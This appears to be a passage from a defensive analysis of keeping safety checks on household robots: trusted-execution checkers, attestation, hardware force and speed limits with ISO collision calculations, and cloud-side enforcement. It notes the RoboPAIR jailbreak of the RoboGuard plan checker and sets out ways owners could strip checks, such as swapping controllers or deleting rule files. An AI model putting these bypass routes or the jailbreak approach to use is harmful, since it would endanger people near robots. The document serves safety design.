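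The inline layout works only if there is no other route. A maintenance port that reaches the motors directly would undo it, and so would motor drives that obey any computer connected to their cable. (A motor drive is the circuit that feeds current to a motor.)

The check also needs trustworthy information. Chepuri and Srivastava's authorisation program depends on nine trusted components, including a key store, a clock and the software that estimates the robot's state. If an attacker compromises the program or the information it trusts, its formal guarantees no longer apply. Chepuri and Srivastava mention hardware isolation only as a possibility, and say that a small, predictable program makes it more practical. For the oil, the secure side would also need its own camera feed and recognition software, which are much larger than the simple checks in the systems researchers have built so far.

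### What researchers have built

*Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) describes an early system that ran a check inside TrustZone on a Raspberry Pi that controlled a robotic vehicle. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, tested a similar system, SCATE, on a small rover, a drone's flight controller, a robot arm and a medical syringe pump. The checks were simple limits, such as a maximum angle for each joint of the arm.

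Speed was the main problem. Each switch to the secure side took about 66 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi. The rover issued four motor commands every 200 milliseconds, but checking all four took 261 milliseconds. All four machines missed their deadlines when SCATE checked every command, so Hasan and Mohan had it check a random half of the commands or slightly fewer. SCATE then caught bad commands after one to three control cycles on average. The arm was slowest, averaging three 250-millisecond cycles, and in the slowest 1% of trials it took at least 12 cycles, or 3 seconds, which is much longer than a robot could take to spill a pan of oil.

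Random checking also seems to require the advisory layout. Commands that SCATE doesn't select go straight from the normal side to the motors, so the normal side must have its own route to the motors. An owner who controlled the normal side could presumably send every command by that route.

Longari and colleagues avoided the delays by using a microcontroller, which doesn't have to run Linux. Their system, CyFence, protects a car's anti-lock brakes. The ordinary brake controller stays on the normal side, where engineers can update it. The secure side holds the sensor readings, the program that checks the controller's output and a plan for when something goes wrong.

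CyFence checks wheel slip, a number that runs from 0 for a freely rolling wheel to 1 for a locked one. The target is 0.12. At time *t*, slip has to stay within this range:

target ± e^(−ωξt)

ω measures how quickly the controller responds, and ξ measures how strongly it damps oscillations. At the start, e⁰ = 1, so the range covers every possible value of slip. The range then narrows towards the target, because a working controller should be bringing slip closer to it. Engineers can calculate the range in advance, so the secure side needs nothing from the controller it is checking.

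In simulations, CyFence took between 0.18 and 0.88 seconds to detect tampering. A car braking from 126 to 18 kilometres an hour normally needed 62.9 metres. The most disruptive attack increased this to 90.7 metres, but when CyFence switched to a backup controller, the car needed 63.9 metres. On a robot arm, the same method could confirm that the elbow was moving correctly towards the commanded angle, but not whether the arm should move there.

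*Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) comes closest to what a robot with a plan checker would need. Habeeb and Chen built a drone in which a Raspberry Pi plans the route and sends it to a separate autopilot over a serial cable. Without protection, any program on the Raspberry Pi could use that cable to crash the drone. Ringmaster reserves the cable and the obstacle-detecting laser scanner for the secure side, and runs the route planner there too. Linux still supplies the network connection and file storage, but the planner never has to wait for Linux.

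Habeeb and Chen then tried to make the drone fail to avoid an obstacle that appeared in its path. Without Ringmaster, they only had to stop the route planner. With Ringmaster, they couldn't make the drone fail even by crashing Linux.

Ringmaster's secure operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million for Linux, but it would still be hard to test as completely as Anderson's panel required.

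| System | Cost in speed | What the attacker can do | Attacker holding the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCATE (Hasan and Mohan) | About 66 ms per switch on a Raspberry Pi | Tamper with the control software | Excluded |
| CyFence (Longari and colleagues) | 0.027 or 0.502 ms of each 5 ms control cycle, depending on how it calculates the range | Change the controller's code or load altered firmware | Replacing the chip not considered |
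| Ringmaster (Habeeb and Chen) | 0–3% lower throughput for files and network | Control the whole main operating system | Excluded |

The speed results are encouraging for small checks, with CyFence's slower version using about 10% of each control cycle and its faster one about 0.5%. The researchers were mostly thinking of intruders, but the attackers in the table have roughly the same powers as an owner with administrator access. A maker could therefore use an inline design to stop such an owner from removing a simple check, though few seem to do so. Habeeb and Chen had difficulty finding real products that use trusted execution to keep time-critical control running, and observed that makers seem to use it mostly for secure boot and cryptography.

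### When the attacker owns the robot

Unlike an intruder, an owner with tools has no deadline and nobody to hide from. The owner can also open the casing, measure what happens inside and buy a second robot to practise on. Researchers demonstrated physical attacks on commercial trusted hardware in 2025.

Most owners wouldn't need an attack of that kind, because they could replace the controller altogether. The motors would work with any new controller that sent the right signals. The old controller's secrets would stay safe, but it would no longer control the robot. The Go2's single main board would make the replacement fairly easy.

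A maker can respond by giving each motor drive a key, so that it accepts commands only from the original controller. On a robot with 20 joints, an owner would then have to replace 20 drives as well as the controller. That might cost more than the robot is worth to the owner, but the keys would also stop an independent repairer from fitting a second-hand motor without the maker's help.

Designers of AI chips have thought harder about hostile owners. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. Tampering with the enclosure erases the secret keys inside and can also permanently disable the chip. A government might use such a device to make sure that a data centre keeps to an agreement on chip use.

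Erasing keys in response to tampering would work less well on a robot than on an AI chip. The chip is itself the valuable part, so an owner who destroys it gains nothing. Much of a robot's value is in its motors, gears and frame, which survive when the controller erases its keys. A sealed enclosure could prevent their reuse only if it also contained the motor drives, and even then the owner could fit other drives to the same motors.

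Robots vibrate and fall over, which could also trigger a false alarm in a sensitive enclosure and disable a robot whose owner had done nothing wrong. Heat is a problem even for AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that any enclosure has to let heat out without weakening its security, and that nobody has extensively tested existing protections on such chips.

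Even so, forcing owners to replace parts could prevent many accidents. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a published workaround raised accidents from 17 a year to 71. Suppose the workaround instead required buying and fitting a new board, and 5% of the 8,100 casual owners whom the lock had stopped did so. Those 405 owners would add about four accidents a year, for a total of 21.

### How attestation works

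Attestation doesn't try to stop the owner from changing anything. It lets someone else find out about the change. Jakkamsetti, Kim and Tsudik (2023), in *Caveat (IoT) Emptor*, describe the usual exchange between a device and a trusted verifier. For a robot that wants to enter an office building, it could work like this:

1. The building's computer sends the robot a random number that it has never used before.
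2. The protected region measures the robot's software by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
3. It signs the hash and the random number together, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The building's computer checks the signature, compares the hash with a list of approved versions and decides whether to open the door.

Without the random number, the owner could record a valid answer, remove the plan checker and replay the recording at the door.

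An owner who replaces the whole controller also fails this test, because the new controller has no approved key. This is attestation's main advantage over secure boot, which the same replacement would defeat. An owner who extracted the key could still sign a false report, and a valid signature doesn't prove that the computer that produced it is driving the motors.

The measurement shows only which software was present at one moment. *Privadome* (2022), a proposal for delivery drones, acknowledges that the software could change between being checked and being used. The measurement also covers only what the designer chose to include. If the hash includes RoboGuard's program but not its file of rules, an owner could delete every rule and still pass the check.

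A robot may also have several computers, and attestation may not cover all of them. In *Privaros*, Beck, Vijeev and Ganapathy (2020) wanted drones to attest every onboard computer, but could cover only the one that ran applications because flight-control boards had no trusted hardware. On a household robot, this would mean checking the planner's computer but not the motor controllers.

### What can someone withhold?

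A failed attestation has no effect unless someone acts on it. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019), a study of robot software, left open who should validate a robot's attestation and what should happen if it fails. For attestation to keep a check in place, a verifier must be able to withhold something the owner wants.

Privaros uses attestation to control entry to an airspace. A university or a block of flats can set rules for visiting delivery drones, such as a ban on storing or transmitting video, and challenge any drone on its route to prove that it is running the software that enforces them. Beck and colleagues designed this partly to deal with a delivery company's employee who secretly replaces the software. They did not try to address physical tricks such as clipping on an extra camera, and suggested that regulators could require an inspection before each drone leaves the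 warehouse.

They also assumed that the drones belong to companies with reputations and contracts to protect, which would lose business if buildings turned their drones away. The owner of a robot that never leaves the house doesn't face that risk.

Under India's drone rules, as Beck and colleagues describe them, the aviation authority reviews each flight plan and signs a permission, and the drone may take off only after checking that signature. At the higher certification level, trusted hardware must do this check. But the check still runs inside the drone, where an owner with tools might replace it.

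In PAISA, a system by Jakkamsetti and colleagues, a device regularly broadcasts to people nearby what sensors and moving parts it has, along with a signed report on whether its software is intact. The secure part of the device controls the timer and the radio, so the broadcasts continue even if someone takes over all the ordinary software. A babysitter could learn from a phone that the robot in the kitchen had failed its check, and stay out of its way or refuse the job. But PAISA can't make a home-made or non-compliant device announce anything, and it doesn't protect against physical attacks.

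Insurers could also ask for attestations, and charge more or refuse a claim if the checker was missing. They would learn little from a yearly request, because an owner could reinstall the checker for the day. They would need a record of what the robot ran between requests.

Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, propose a tamper-evident log for robots and other systems. They accept that if an attacker controls the whole machine, and perhaps has physical possession of it, designers can at best detect the tampering. Their design seals log entries with secret values so that later changes to them show. It can verify entries made before the attacker took control, but not those the attacker writes afterwards. This could be enough for an insurer to tell when a robot's log stopped being reliable, provided the security module's secret values remain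 safe.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that casings that show when they have been opened suit devices that someone can inspect and whose misuse doesn't need to be prevented immediately. A rental company can inspect its robots when customers return them, but few people would let an inspector into their home to check a seal. Evidence that someone removed the checker last month also comes too late to protect a child from a robot carrying hot oil.

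A company could also withhold access to a model, most simply by running it on its own servers. Alternatively, a developer could supply encrypted weights that only a robot with an intact checker can decrypt. But the owner could use an open-weight model instead, and would then not need anything from anyone who might require attestation.

### What the locks cost

Secure boot makes the owner depend on the maker's private key for as long as the robot lasts. A thief who copies the key can sign altered firmware that every robot of that model will accept. The maker can switch to another key only if it built in spare keys at the factory. If the maker loses the key, nobody can update the locked software again.

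The same thing happens if the maker goes out of business and nobody takes over its keys. A trusted third party could hold copies, but they could leak from there too. The maker could also publish a final update that unlocks the robots, which would let owners maintain them but also remove the checks.

Locked software also prevents owners from fixing security flaws themselves. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* describes a reported flaw in the wireless set-up of Unitree's robots that could give an attacker full control and might let the attack spread between nearby robots. On a fully locked robot, an owner who knew how to fix such a flaw would still have to wait for the maker. If the protected part couldn't be updated at all, even the maker couldn't correct a mistake in it. But Longari and colleagues warn that an update procedure also gives attackers another way in, which is one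 of their reasons for keeping the protected part small.

Attestation can also reduce privacy. In Privaros, a drone's public key identifies it to the aviation authority and to every place it visits. If a household robot used the same scheme, shops and offices could combine their records to follow its movements, and often its owner's. Cryptographers have designed attestations that show only that a device belongs to an approved group, but these make it harder to exclude a single robot whose key has leaked. PAISA's announcements can travel up to 100 metres over Wi-Fi, far enough for neighbours to learn which robots and cameras someone owns.

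Locks can also hinder owners who are trying to protect their privacy. The same survey of robot dogs cites a report that Unitree's G1 regularly sent joint and battery data and recorded sound to remote servers. The owner of a locked robot can block that traffic at the home router but can't remove the program that sends it.

A maker could avoid many of these drawbacks by using its own key to lock only a small safety controller that is the sole route to the motors, and letting owners install their own keys on the main computer. Secure boot would then check the main computer's software against the owner's key. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* warns that a legitimate owner of a Go2 can't verify that nobody has tampered with its software, and an owner-held key would help with that. The owner could also repair the main software if the maker disappeared. But the plan checker would be on the main computer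 too, where the maker's key wouldn't protect it.

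## What can force, speed and power limits in hardware guarantee?

A robot with weak motors stays weak whatever software its owner installs. Feng and colleagues call a robot's physical layer, which includes its motors and sensors, the last line of defence against physical harm. Hardware can guarantee that a robot never exceeds a certain force or speed, but not that nobody gets hurt. A robot within those limits can still spill hot oil, and a two-legged robot can injure someone by falling over with its motors off.

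### Limits in software and limits in the body

Many robots have motors strong enough to injure someone and software that limits them. The software may cap the robot's speed in firmware or use impedance control, which makes an arm give way when someone pushes it, as if it were on a spring. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) uses impedance control to make simulated arms behave as if they were lighter, so that they can move faster and still meet the limits on contact force. If an owner removed that software and kept the higher speed, the arm would hit with its full weight.

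Other limits come from the robot's parts:

| Part | How it limits the robot | What an owner would have to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Small motor | Can't produce more than a certain torque | The motor and usually its drive |
| Current-limited power supply | Caps the current, and so the torque | The supply |
| Low gearing | Multiplies the motor's torque less | The gearbox |
| Slip clutch | Slips when the torque on a joint passes a preset value | The clutch |
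| Light limbs | Carry less energy at a given speed | The limbs |
| Padding | Softens a blow and spreads it over more skin | Nothing, since padding comes off |

A low gear ratio also makes a limb easier to push away. A gearbox with a ratio of 100 multiplies the motor's torque by 100, but it multiplies the inertia of the motor's spinning part by 100², or 10,000. Lowering the ratio to 10 cuts the torque to a tenth and that inertia to a hundredth. A designer who wants the lost torque back has to fit a bigger motor.

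A slip clutch limits a joint's torque, so it protects people less the closer to the joint the arm touches them. If the shoulder clutch slips at 25 newton-metres, the robot's hand, half a metre away, can push with at most 25 ÷ 0.5 = 50 newtons, ignoring the weight of the arm. Ten centimetres from the shoulder, the same torque can squeeze a trapped finger with 250 newtons.

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, now has a category called Class I for robots that are weak by construction. A Class I robot's moving parts must weigh at most 10 kilograms, its top speed must be at most 0.25 metres per second, and its maximum force must be at most 50 newtons (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*). It must meet these limits without relying on any safety function, so deleting software can't make it stronger or faster than its class allows. All other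 robots are Class II, and IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, expects these to be the vast majority. A robot on wheels will usually be Class II because the weight of its moving base counts towards the 10-kilogram limit.

Class II robots depend on safety functions, which have to be very reliable. One way to comply is to show that a function will have fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 260 years of continuous running. That figure covers equipment faults and doesn't measure how easily an owner could switch the function off.

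Even a Class I robot could carry the pan of hot oil. A force of 50 newtons can hold up about 5 kilograms, and the pan weighs 2.

### How fast can a robot safely hit someone?

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, limits the force with which a robot may touch each part of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted the specification's contact limits unchanged. They also explain how the specification converts a force into a speed.

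The model treats a collision as two weights with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R and moves at speed v. The body part has an effective mass m_H and is at rest. The spring represents the person's flesh and has stiffness k.

1. The robot compresses the flesh until both masses move at the same speed. This is the moment of greatest force.
2. By conservation of momentum, that shared speed is m_R·v / (m_R + m_H).
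3. The moving masses have then lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R.
4. The energy has gone into the spring, which stores E = F²/2k when it pushes back with force F.
5. Setting the two equal gives F²/2k = ½μv², so the highest safe speed is v = F/√(μk).

The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of whatever it is carrying. A robot with 20 kilograms of moving parts that is carrying the 2-kilogram pan has an estimated effective mass of 12 kilograms.

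Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce the specification's limits for the hand and the chest, which are both 140 newtons for steady pressure and 280 newtons for the first half-second of contact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) confirms the 280-newton limit for the back of the hand.

For the hand, μ = (0.6 × 12) / (0.6 + 12) = 0.57 kilograms. A stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre is 75,000 newtons per metre, so v = 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 metres per second. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

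| What the 12 kg robot hits | Effective mass | Stiffness (N/mm) | Force limit | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.6 kg | 75 | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 | 280 N | 0.58 m/s |
| Hand trapped against a table | Can't move away | 75 | 280 N | 0.30 m/s |
| Face, using the steady limit | 4.4 kg | 75 | 65 N | 0.13 m/s |

Although the chest is softer than the hand, the robot's speed limit is lower for contact with the chest, because an impact pushes a free hand out of the way but mostly doesn't move the chest. A trapped hand loses this advantage because it can't move away. If the robot keeps pressing for more than half a second, the force limit also drops to 140 newtons.

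The specification has no separate formula for trapped body parts. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the trapped part as infinitely heavy, as the table does. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) found four ways to read the specification for a short blow to a trapped body part. A maker who chose the reading that permits the highest speed could ship a robot that moves much faster than the table's third row allows.

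Padding helps by lowering the stiffness. A pad of 25 newtons per millimetre between the robot and the hand cuts the combined stiffness to a quarter, from 75 to 18.75 newtons per millimetre. This doubles the speed limit for a free hand to 2.7 metres per second, at least until the pad is squashed flat.

### Whom the limits leave out

The force limits come mainly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes earlier recommendations by the German accident insurers' institute. Pain begins well before injury, so the limits are cautious for people like the volunteers. Still, ISO (2016) wrote in the specification that it expected the values to change in later editions.

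None of the volunteers were children, and putting a child's weight into the formula doesn't solve the problem. If a small child's chest has an effective mass of 10 kilograms (a guess) and nothing else changes, the speed limit rises from 0.58 to 0.76 metres per second, because the robot can push a lighter body away more easily. This doesn't justify a higher limit for children, because it assumes that a child's chest can take as much force as an adult's. If it can take only half as much, the limit falls to 0.38 metres per second. The right numbers would have to come from measurements on children, which are hard to justify ethically.

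A child sitting on the floor also has their face at about the height of an adult's shin. Even the adult speed limit for the face is only 0.13 metres per second, at which a robot would take nearly 40 seconds to cross a 5-metre room.

The specification doesn't cover household robots or any other non-industrial robots, though ISO (2016) says its principles can be useful elsewhere. ISO 10218-2 also excludes places open to the public, according to ISO (2025). A standard for household robots is being drafted, and BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) lists a draft published in January. According to ISO, another draft, of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, recognises that people of any age or ability may use a service robot.

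The force limits also don't account for sharp objects, because they assume that the robot touches about a square centimetre of skin. Zanella and colleagues note that the safe speed falls in proportion to that area. If the robot holds a knife whose tip touches one square millimetre, a hundredth of the assumed area, its speed limit near a free hand drops from 1.35 metres per second to 1.35 centimetres per second. A kitchen robot that slow would not be useful, so a maker would need another way to keep knives away from people.

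### Cutting the torque

Safe torque off is a circuit that stops a motor from turning under power. A motor drive turns the motor by switching transistors on and off in a certain pattern, and the circuit blocks the signals to those transistors. The motor then produces no torque, even if the robot's software keeps sending commands to move. Designers normally wire the circuit so that a broken connection also cuts the torque.

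An emergency stop circuit that cuts motor torque works with any planner and any movement software, so it is one of the best protections against an owner who changes only software. But something has to trigger it, such as a person pressing a button or a sensor in a doorway. The circuit also removes only torque, so a rolling robot coasts for a while and a raised arm drops unless a brake holds it. If the arm is holding a pan of oil, the emergency stop could spill it.

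The problem is worse on a humanoid because it needs its motors to stay upright. The energy of a fall is the robot's weight multiplied by the distance its centre of mass drops. The table's values are based on an assumed drop from half the robot's height to a tenth of it.

| Robot | Mass | Height | Drop | Energy of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microduck | 0.8 kg | 0.25 m | 0.10 m | 0.8 joules |
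| Unitree R1 | 29 kg | 1.2 m | 0.48 m | 136 joules |
| Digit, an earlier version | 65 kg | 1.75 m | 0.70 m | 446 joules |

In the contact model, an adult chest can absorb 280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules before reaching the force limit. A falling R1 has 87 times that much energy. Most of it would normally go into the floor and the robot, so the comparison overstates a typical injury. But a child lying between the robot and the floor can't move out of the way.

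If the R1 topples like a stiff pole, its head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.2) ≈ 5.9 metres per second, about ten times the chest speed limit worked out above. A robot that bends its knees would land more slowly.

Agility Robotics, the American maker of Digit, therefore chose an emergency stop that leaves the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Engineers call this a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety functions run on a separate safety controller. An earlier version of the robot had only a remote stop button, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*.

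A humanoid needs working balance software to stop safely. An owner who replaces the movement software can still rely on safe torque off to stop a wheeled robot, but a humanoid might fall over when someone presses the stop button. A maker could reduce this risk by storing a simple sitting-down routine on the safety controller, with its own balance sensor, and cutting the torque once the robot is down. The routine would need to be able to override the owner's software and control the legs.

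### Where the standards for balancing robots stand

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, and it still faced further rounds of comment and voting. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Companies are moving faster, and Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months.

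The finished standard won't cover homes either. The draft applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it explicitly excludes household robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, and hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. ISO 10218-2 has a similar exclusion for loads. A pan of oil at 180°C is a dangerous load in the same sense, so even a factory robot that met both standards could be unsafe when carrying one.

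China has moved faster and published six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). For a robot the size of the R1, with an effective mass of 14.5 kilograms, the ISO formula gives a speed limit of 0.54 metres per second for contact with the chest, so the recommended speed is just low enough. It is slightly too high for a robot as heavy as the earlier Digit, whose limit is 0.42 metres per second.

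A robot's feet also swing faster than it walks. Each foot stands still for about half of every stride, so it has to move about twice as fast as the body during the other half. At the recommended walking speed, a swinging foot averages about 1 metre per second. That exceeds the chest limit, which is 0.84 metres per second even if the leg's effective mass is only 5 kilograms.

Under the same standards, a humanoid should be able to walk at 1 metre per second or more and, preferably, move loads of over 15 kilograms. A robot that meets them can therefore move faster than the speed recommended near people, and only software that an owner might replace slows it down.

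### Strong robots and weak ones

Designers can make a robot safe by making it weak, but this also makes it less useful. Microduck is so light that the energy of its fall is below the limit for an adult's chest, but it couldn't carry a cup of tea.

Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, relies on sensors and software rather than low force to protect people. It can carry 50 pounds (23 kilograms), up from about 35 pounds, and is designed to work near people without the barriers earlier Digits needed, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Holding up 23 kilograms takes about 220 newtons, more than four times the Class I limit and well above the 140 newtons allowed for steady pressure on a chest. When the robot detects people, its software makes it move away, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*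 (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Agility's technology chief as saying that the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

Sitting makes sense for a humanoid because a seated robot doesn't have as far to fall and can lose power more safely. But without the detection software, Digit 5 would be a strong machine that can't detect people. This matters less in a warehouse, where the customer's safety staff can supervise the robot, than it would in a home. Agility seems to be in no hurry to enter homes. Hurst, one of its leaders, said household humanoids were more than ten years away, according to Stacker.

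1X's NEO, a home robot, falls somewhere between the two. 1X says it weighs about 30 kilograms, less than half as much as the earlier Digit, and has a soft body and motors that move its joints by pulling tendons. Those features reduce the force of a collision but do less to prevent crushing, because a robot that can carry 25 kilograms can also press on someone with about 245 newtons unless software stops it.

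Some designs limit where a robot can go or make it easy for a bystander to stop. ThreeHalves, a four-legged rescue machine from the Californian company Satyress, stands over six feet tall and can hold chainsaws. Its maker says it has brakes and pin locks that immobilise it if a system fails, and air tanks that anyone can pierce to stop it. It fits badly through ordinary doorways, and customers can order larger horns that keep it out of pedestrian doors altogether, according to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026). Some people online suspect the project is a work of art. Even so, no software change can remove the limit set by horns too wide for a door. A household robot has to fit through doors, so its maker could use this kind of limit only for a few places, such as a cupboard of cleaning products with an opening too narrow for the robot's arm.

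Robots can also hurt people when no one has removed a safety function. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) describes a video of a humanoid, apparently a Unitree G1, accidentally kicking a child in the chest. The video shows that a child's chest can be level with a humanoid's swinging foot, a case for which the ISO limits have no data, though a single video is weak evidence of how often this happens. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, but that research lagged in adopting the key standards.

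### What a weak robot can still do

Limiting a robot's motors cannot make a pan of hot cooking oil safe around a child, because the heat that would burn the child comes from the stove. A kilogram of oil at 180°C releases roughly 290,000 joules as it cools to body temperature, while the limit on the force a robot may apply to a person's chest corresponds to 1.6 joules.

Weak robots can still do other kinds of harm. Fifty newtons is enough to turn on a gas hob, hold a burning cloth against a curtain, pour out a bottle of bleach or open the front door for a toddler. Recording a lodger through a bedroom door takes no force. Preventing these harms requires a check that considers the context of an action, and the owner can delete that check.

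An owner can also make a weak robot stronger, but this takes more than installing a file. Larger motors usually need new drives, a bigger power supply and stronger gears, and a light frame may bend under them. As with a replacement controller, each owner has to buy and fit the parts, even if someone publishes the instructions. Few people would do this to stop a robot from taking a longer route when it carries a pan, but more would do it to make the robot useful, since a robot too weak to hurt anyone is also too weak to lift a full laundry basket. A maker who chooses weak motors therefore has to find useful tasks that need no more than 50 newtons.

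## Does running the model in the cloud let its provider enforce safety?

A robot with weak motors can still carry hot oil past a child. A plan checker could prevent this, but the owner can delete it if it runs locally. A company that supplies the planner can stop the owner from deleting the checker by running both in the cloud, on its own servers. This protection lasts only while the owner uses that company's model. If the company refuses a request, the owner can download an open-weight model instead, and most household tasks probably don't need the best model available.

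### What a provider can do from its own servers

The robot sends the provider an instruction and a description of its surroundings, and the provider sends back a plan. The provider can run any checker it chooses before replying. The owner can't delete that checker, even with administrator access to the robot, because it runs on the provider's servers. The owner also never receives the model's weights, so they can't train away its refusals unless the provider sells fine-tuning.

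A safety checker in a data centre can also be more capable than one on a robot, because the strongest models are far too large for a robot's onboard computer. RoboGuard let through more unsafe plans when its designers weakened the reasoning of the model that wrote its constraints.

The provider also sees all its customers' requests. RoboPAIR, the program that attacked RoboGuard, used fifteen queries per attempt. A provider could notice that an account had rephrased the same forbidden request fifteen times, and suspend the account. When everything runs locally, only the owner could notice this pattern.

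A provider needs more than one alarm to suspend an account fairly, though. The earlier example, which used invented numbers, had 100,000 home robots and 100 owners who intended harm. Suppose each robot makes 50 plans a day and the checker wrongly flags one plan in a thousand, producing 5,000 false alarms a day. If each malicious owner makes one harmful request a month, there are about three real ones a day. A provider that suspended people after a single alarm would punish about 1,500 innocent owners for every guilty one. It can still block a flagged plan immediately, since wrongly blocking one plan harms an owner much less than disabling the robot.

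Central updates are another advantage of the cloud, as a recent security fix shows. A researcher found that a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to send commands to other Shark vacuums. The maker fixed this on its servers in July 2026 without owners having to install anything, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). A provider could add a rule about hot oil to every customer's robot in the same way. By contrast, Posch reports that a year-old flaw could still be exploited on the Unitree robot dog that Benn Jordan examined in 2026.

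### The ChatGPT rifle

In January 2025, OpenAI suspended the account of a customer who had built a robotic gun. The engineer, who goes by STS 3D online, had mounted a rifle on a motorised device about the size of a washing machine. Tangermann's *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* describes a video in which the engineer tells ChatGPT that they are under attack from the front left and front right. The rifle swings round and fires what appear to be blanks. OpenAI's Realtime API, an interface for spoken conversation with its models, interpreted the commands and supplied a cheerful voice.

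The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* confirms that OpenAI revoked the engineer's access to its interface. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, the company said it had found the violation before journalists asked about it. OpenAI's rules forbid customers to develop or use weapons with its services, or "to automate certain systems that can affect personal safety". The second rule could also cover a household robot that carries hot oil, depending on what "certain" means.

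The cut-off took away the service that turned the engineer's speech into directions, but left the rifle, the motors and the software that drove them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* suggests that the model only had to produce simple directions for the machine to follow, and notes that many open models could do the same. OpenAI released its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, seven months later, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Whether the engineer switched to another model is unknown.

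It is also unclear how OpenAI found out. Gizmodo writes that the company had viewed the video, which was already spreading on social media. If the video alerted OpenAI, the case is little evidence that a provider would detect an owner who does something dangerous at home and doesn't post it. The engineer also happened to mention an attack. If an owner asks only for a turn to the left, the provider can't tell from the request what is turning.

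The provider also chooses which uses to forbid. Tangermann reports that about a year before the rifle case, OpenAI had deleted a ban on "weapons development" and "military and warfare" from its policy. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with two defence companies on a Pentagon contest. Its technology would turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for drones, which is close to what it did for the rifle. People familiar with the plan said the technology would have no role in targeting or in integrating weapons. There are reasons to treat a military contractor differently from a hobbyist, but a family that relies on a cloud provider to protect its children depends on rules that the provider can change.

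### Why reflexes stay on the robot

A cloud provider can approve a robot's plan, but it mostly can't supervise the movements that carry it out, because messages take time and connections fail.

Balance is the clearest example. A standing humanoid behaves roughly like a weight on top of a pole. If it starts with a small lean θ₀ and nothing corrects it, the lean grows as

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g)

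Here h is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.2 metres tall with its centre of mass at 0.6 metres, τ is about 0.25 seconds. Without correction, a lean of 1 degree grows to only about 1.1 degrees after a tenth of a second, but after a full second it reaches 28 degrees and the robot is falling. A fast connection might deliver a correction in a tenth of a second under good conditions, but a large model often takes longer than a second to reply, and a home connection can drop out for much longer.

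Balance, collision avoidance and motor control have to run on the robot. A model on a server can send short batches of movements to a slow, stable machine, such as an arm bolted to a table, but the robot still needs local software to respond when the next batch doesn't arrive.

Even a carefully checked plan soon goes out of date. A robot rolling at 0.5 metres per second takes two seconds to cover 1 metre, the distance Kim and colleagues wanted to keep between a hot pan and a child. If the child walks into the hallway just after the provider approves the route, only the robot can react in time.

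The provider also depends on the robot to report its surroundings accurately and follow the model's instructions. If the robot accepts the owner's software, the owner can make it leave a child out of its description of the room, or drive into the living room when instructed to go to the hallway. Attestation could show the provider which software the robot is running, but only if the robot has the protected hardware that attestation requires.

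### Permissions that expire

A mixed design could keep the contextual check in the cloud and give the robot's safety controller the job of enforcing the answer. The Indian drone rules that Beck and colleagues described in 2020 required a signed permission for each flight. A household version could work like this:

1. The safety controller generates a random number and starts a timer.
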